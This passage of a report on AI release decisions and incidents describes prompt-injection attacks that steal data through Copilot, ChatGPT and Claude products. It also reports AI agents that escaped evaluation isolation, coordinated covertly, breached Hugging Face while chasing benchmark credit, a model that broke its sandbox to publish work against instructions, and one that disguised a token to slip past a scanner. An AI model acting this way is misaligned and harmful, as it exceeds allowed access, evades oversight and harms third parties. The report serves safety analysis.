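GPT-6 Astra is the only model in the table that a developer delayed because of a threshold in its own framework, and OpenAI released it within a month. Developers kept two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public altogether, though no published threshold required it. Companies can therefore be stricter than their frameworks, but a customer couldn't have predicted either decision from the published rules, and a later management could decide differently without breaking them.

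Outside events gave OpenAI reasons both to release GPT-6.1 and to hold it back. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days before OpenAI announced its decision, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to launch. But Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development on the day of the announcement, and executives of several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model with known scope problems that week would have been awkward. None of this proves that politics affected the decision, since Jain's explanation is sufficient by itself.

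Anthropic's choice to hold Mythos back is better evidence of restraint because the company clearly lost something by it. Amodei later said the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. His estimate can't be checked from outside, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, but the company did keep a commercially valuable model from the public for months.

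### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders could check some of these decisions if they worked inside the companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

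METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, largely because of help from AI. In September, Anthropic had said it was still below its threshold of a sustained doubling caused by AI.

METR's estimate suggests that the company was close to that threshold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR and the company may also measure pace differently. The article adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If that is correct, readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would most want to see the data.

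OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro, the assessors may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. Outside testers usually get much less in the days before a launch. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

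The outside reviews have considerable limits. thezvi reports that METR's review covers a single training run, less than METR had proposed. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses solely in-house. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That might well deter someone who thought managers had ignored a bad test result.

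thezvi's most serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the first task on Amodei's list. An assessor could find a flaw in an alignment test without ever learning whether managers had overruled the people who ran it. Transluce's proposed second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to filling this gap, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

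OpenAI also fired three safety employees that autumn, reportedly for sharing information improperly while working with outside researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, he wrote on X that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, said auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. The three may have personal reasons to criticise OpenAI, but they also saw the negotiations from inside. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, remaining staff may now be more cautious about talking to assessors.

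In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that neither company has fully kept its promise. He accepts that openness is burdensome and that a company with nothing to hide about safety still has trade secrets to protect. These are good reasons to redact technical details, but weaker reasons to keep assessors from learning who approved a release and which objections that person had heard.

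### Decisions that leave no record

The public cases are an unrepresentative sample of release decisions. If testers find a problem and engineers fix it before the developer announces a launch date, outsiders may never learn that the release was in doubt. A model that barely passed, over the objections of a few staff, can look the same to outsiders as one that passed easily.

Some decisions become public only later, through journalists. In the summer of 2022, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic finished its first Claude model and chose to keep testing it. In an interview for TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, published about two years later, Amodei said he still thought the choice was probably right, but "not totally clear-cut".

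In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost ready for release, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Amodei delayed the release even though the company was about to close a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion and its rivals were preparing their own launches. After almost a week of further tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

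The gate worked despite documented commercial pressure, though outsiders at the time would have seen only a slightly later launch. But Amodei helped make this favourable story public by describing the delay to Bloomberg as "painful". A chief executive who had overruled the safety team would have had less reason to discuss it.

Models that stay inside a company can be even harder to follow. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed in a risk report that its staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Mythos 5, for coding and other work. The company had no current plans to release the model externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model can protect the public from misuse, but the risks of internal use remain.

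Because of these gaps, nobody outside the companies can calculate how often a bad test result stops a release. Some stopped releases are known, but not how many models with similar results were released. A company could provide the missing figures by publishing a short entry for every model it reviews, listing the testers' recommendation, the final decision and the name of the person who made it.

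## Failures found outside the planned tests

Even a complete record of release decisions would include only the problems the company's reviewers knew about. Outside researchers have found other problems in products already in use, and some became known only after models had broken into other companies' computers during testing.

### Flaws in products already in use

Outsiders reported all four of the flaws in this table.

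| Product | Surface | Permission involved | Data at risk | Known harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("EchoLeak"), 2025 | Connectors | Reading whatever the employee could read | A firm's internal mail and files | None known to Microsoft | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT for Mac, 2024 | Memory | Saving memories while reading untrusted text | Everything the user typed, and the replies | Demonstration only | OpenAI blocked the route out, not the false memories |
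| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Desktop agent | Reading a folder and contacting Anthropic's own service | Files in that folder | Demonstration only | Anthropic blocked uploads to other people's accounts |
| Claude Code, mid-2025 to January 2026 | Coding tool | Loading a project's settings before the user agreed to trust it | Whatever the user's account could reach | None mentioned by Anthropic | Anthropic made the tool wait for the user's consent |

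*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack much like the one on the mail assistant. Researchers at Aim Security could steal a firm's data by sending one employee an email, and she didn't have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot about her work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Copilot couldn't send mail, but it could put an image in its answer, and her software automatically fetched the image from a web address that contained the stolen data.

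Microsoft had a defence at each step: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list of sites from which images could load. The email got past the classifier because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague, and the researchers found gaps in the other two. Microsoft had evidently foreseen this kind of attack, and each defence might have passed its own test, but separate tests couldn't show whether an attacker could get past all three in a row. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

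The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web and can connect to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so a firm that monitored only its own computers might have seen nothing.

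Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted text could make ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory, which then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. According to Dataconomy (2024), OpenAI at first treated his report as a safety matter, not a security one, and released a partial fix after he demonstrated the theft. Futurism quotes him as saying that the fix closed only the route the data left by. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reported that OpenAI had extended the memory feature to free users and several paid plans at the start of that month. *HackedGPT*, from the security company Tenable, later described more ways to steal memories and chat history, this time with GPT-5. Yet two years after Rehberger's report, OpenAI's card for Astra included no test of a planted memory.

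### What the injection tests could not have caught

PromptArmor, a security company, published an attack on Cowork two days after Anthropic released the product as a research preview. A document with hidden instructions made Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates this with Claude Haiku, a small model, and reports that a similar attack also worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5. Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product. PromptArmor writes that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it when it launched Cowork.

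Anthropic later gave its own account of the Cowork data exfiltration in *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026. Cowork runs code in a sealed environment that can contact only approved addresses, which must include Anthropic's own service. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," and concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. The repaired version checks both where a request is going and whose account it belongs to.

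Injection tests couldn't have revealed this vulnerability because it was in the network rules rather than the model. An engineer could have found it without an AI model by trying to upload a file to a stranger's account. The Claude Code flaw had even less to do with the model. As the tool started up, it ran an attacker's commands from a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

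Other flaws let an attacker widen an agent's permissions. According to Willison's summary, in several of the coding tools that Rehberger examined in August 2025, injected text could make the agent edit its own settings and then run commands without approval. A test that assumed the approval step would stay in place would have missed these flaws.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Tests of indirect injection don't cover this attack, because the instructions came from the user, and Anthropic dropped its measure of direct injection from its system card the same month. VentureBeat called the reasoning for that decision sound, since businesses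 mostly face indirect injection. But in this exercise the user was an honest employee running a prompt someone else had written. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data would have helped.

Anthropic also concluded that the software a company builds itself is often the weakest part of its defences, since its standard isolation tools had held while its custom network filter failed. Custom software is therefore a good place to start testing, but standard software fails too. Researchers at Accomplish AI later exploited a Linux flaw to get Cowork to read and write files across a Mac, well outside the folder they had connected. According to TechRadar, Anthropic reportedly acknowledged the finding without issuing a direct fix, although the next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default.

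A model's good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks in another company's product. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on an older public benchmark. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports a "high success rate" against several leading models, including Opus 4.7, in a Microsoft product that automatically approved certain emails and chat messages. PromptArmor designed its attack for that product, unlike the benchmark's attacks.

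### The Hugging Face breach

All of these flaws were in products that had passed whatever review their makers required. The most serious incident of 2026 happened in July, during a test in which OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software through a service on OpenAI's research network. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They also left each other messages on it, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

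Agents that were stuck on their tasks began looking for answers on outside platforms. One found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. Using these credentials and some other flaws, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its own customers' data.

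Most of the agents had already got the answers by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the benchmark also checks how a model reached its answer, and they hoped to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include it, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. The choice of tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents refused to take part, while others set aside their doubts when another agent posted "GO".

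Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If so, testing only for malicious intent would miss this kind of failure.

OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed the software service, and the security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages. The leaders in charge of that repair didn't know about the message board, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials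 and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had by then used lessons from the incident to improve a monitor.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period included the attack on Hugging Face but excluded both the missed warnings in May and the last days before the alarm, when agents gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Outsiders therefore have an independent account of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how its managers responded.

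### Why a gate before public release comes too late

OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the breach, so a release review could not have prevented it. The first unauthorised message dates from a training run in May, about two months before the attack.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are risky because, to find out how much a model can do, testers remove safeguards, set very hard problems and let the model work for a long time. Agents are most likely to overstep under these same conditions. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Testers therefore face a danger that customers mostly don't, and the isolation around a test has to make up for the missing safeguards.

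Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Agents in a UK AI Security Institute exercise also acted on the live internet.

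Internal use can cause harm too. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which the company asked the model to work on a public contest in training small language models and to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the work.

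OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of later record entries cited it. The harm was small, but withdrawal would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a payroll file.

### How often attacks happen

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not whether criminals use it. The best evidence on use comes from searches of the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions, then checked the matches. They found about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Searches with two other services brought the total to about 15,400.

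Few of these were attempts at theft. The most common template told the AI model to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, the highest rate at which models followed them was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text.

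Google found much the same in its own search, published in April 2026. Most of the injections were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise may come from a few sites. The security company Forcepoint also reported live examples in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

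Both searches would tend to miss the most dangerous attacks. They started from known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", whereas the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier by avoiding that kind of wording. They also covered only public web pages, so they could not find the emails an attacker would send to get one firm's payroll.

People outside the laboratory are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant favourable memories of those companies. The links were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button, and the prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were legitimate businesses looking for customers. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it doesn't estimate how many assistants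 stored such a memory.

Incident reports probably undercount successful data thefts. Anthropic points out that once injected text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The isolation that protects a Cowork user's computer also hides the agent's actions from their employer's security software, so administrators have to check event logs afterwards. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it. Victims who don't know about a theft can't report it, so the absence of known victims is only weak evidence of safety.

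The laboratory attacks don't show that thefts are common. They took skilled people a lot of work, and most of the attacks researchers have found on the web are crude. A developer can reasonably conclude that mass theft by injection had not become routine by early 2026, but not that its own product was safe from a determined attacker. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper.

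### From an incident to a test

Some of these findings lead to new tests. OpenAI says its risk assessments draw on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents, and it built the hidden-prize test for Astra after the Hugging Face breach. The long-running model is a better-documented example because OpenAI describes what it did before and after writing the new tests.

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed this model's failures. Besides the contest entry, the model had once tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token, so the model disguised the token and tried again. Each step might have looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new adversarial tests that resembled real work in length and content. It also found that its models got worse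 at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better.

OpenAI then added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is debatable, because in one missed case the model explored other machines belonging to the same user and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines, for no good reason.

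OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It also says that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Such a link is the right kind of evidence for a test based on an incident, but OpenAI published no figures for it. OpenAI also changed the model, the monitor and the tests together, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed.

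The lessons also did not reach every part of the company in time. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which had been working in evaluations that its monitors didn't cover.
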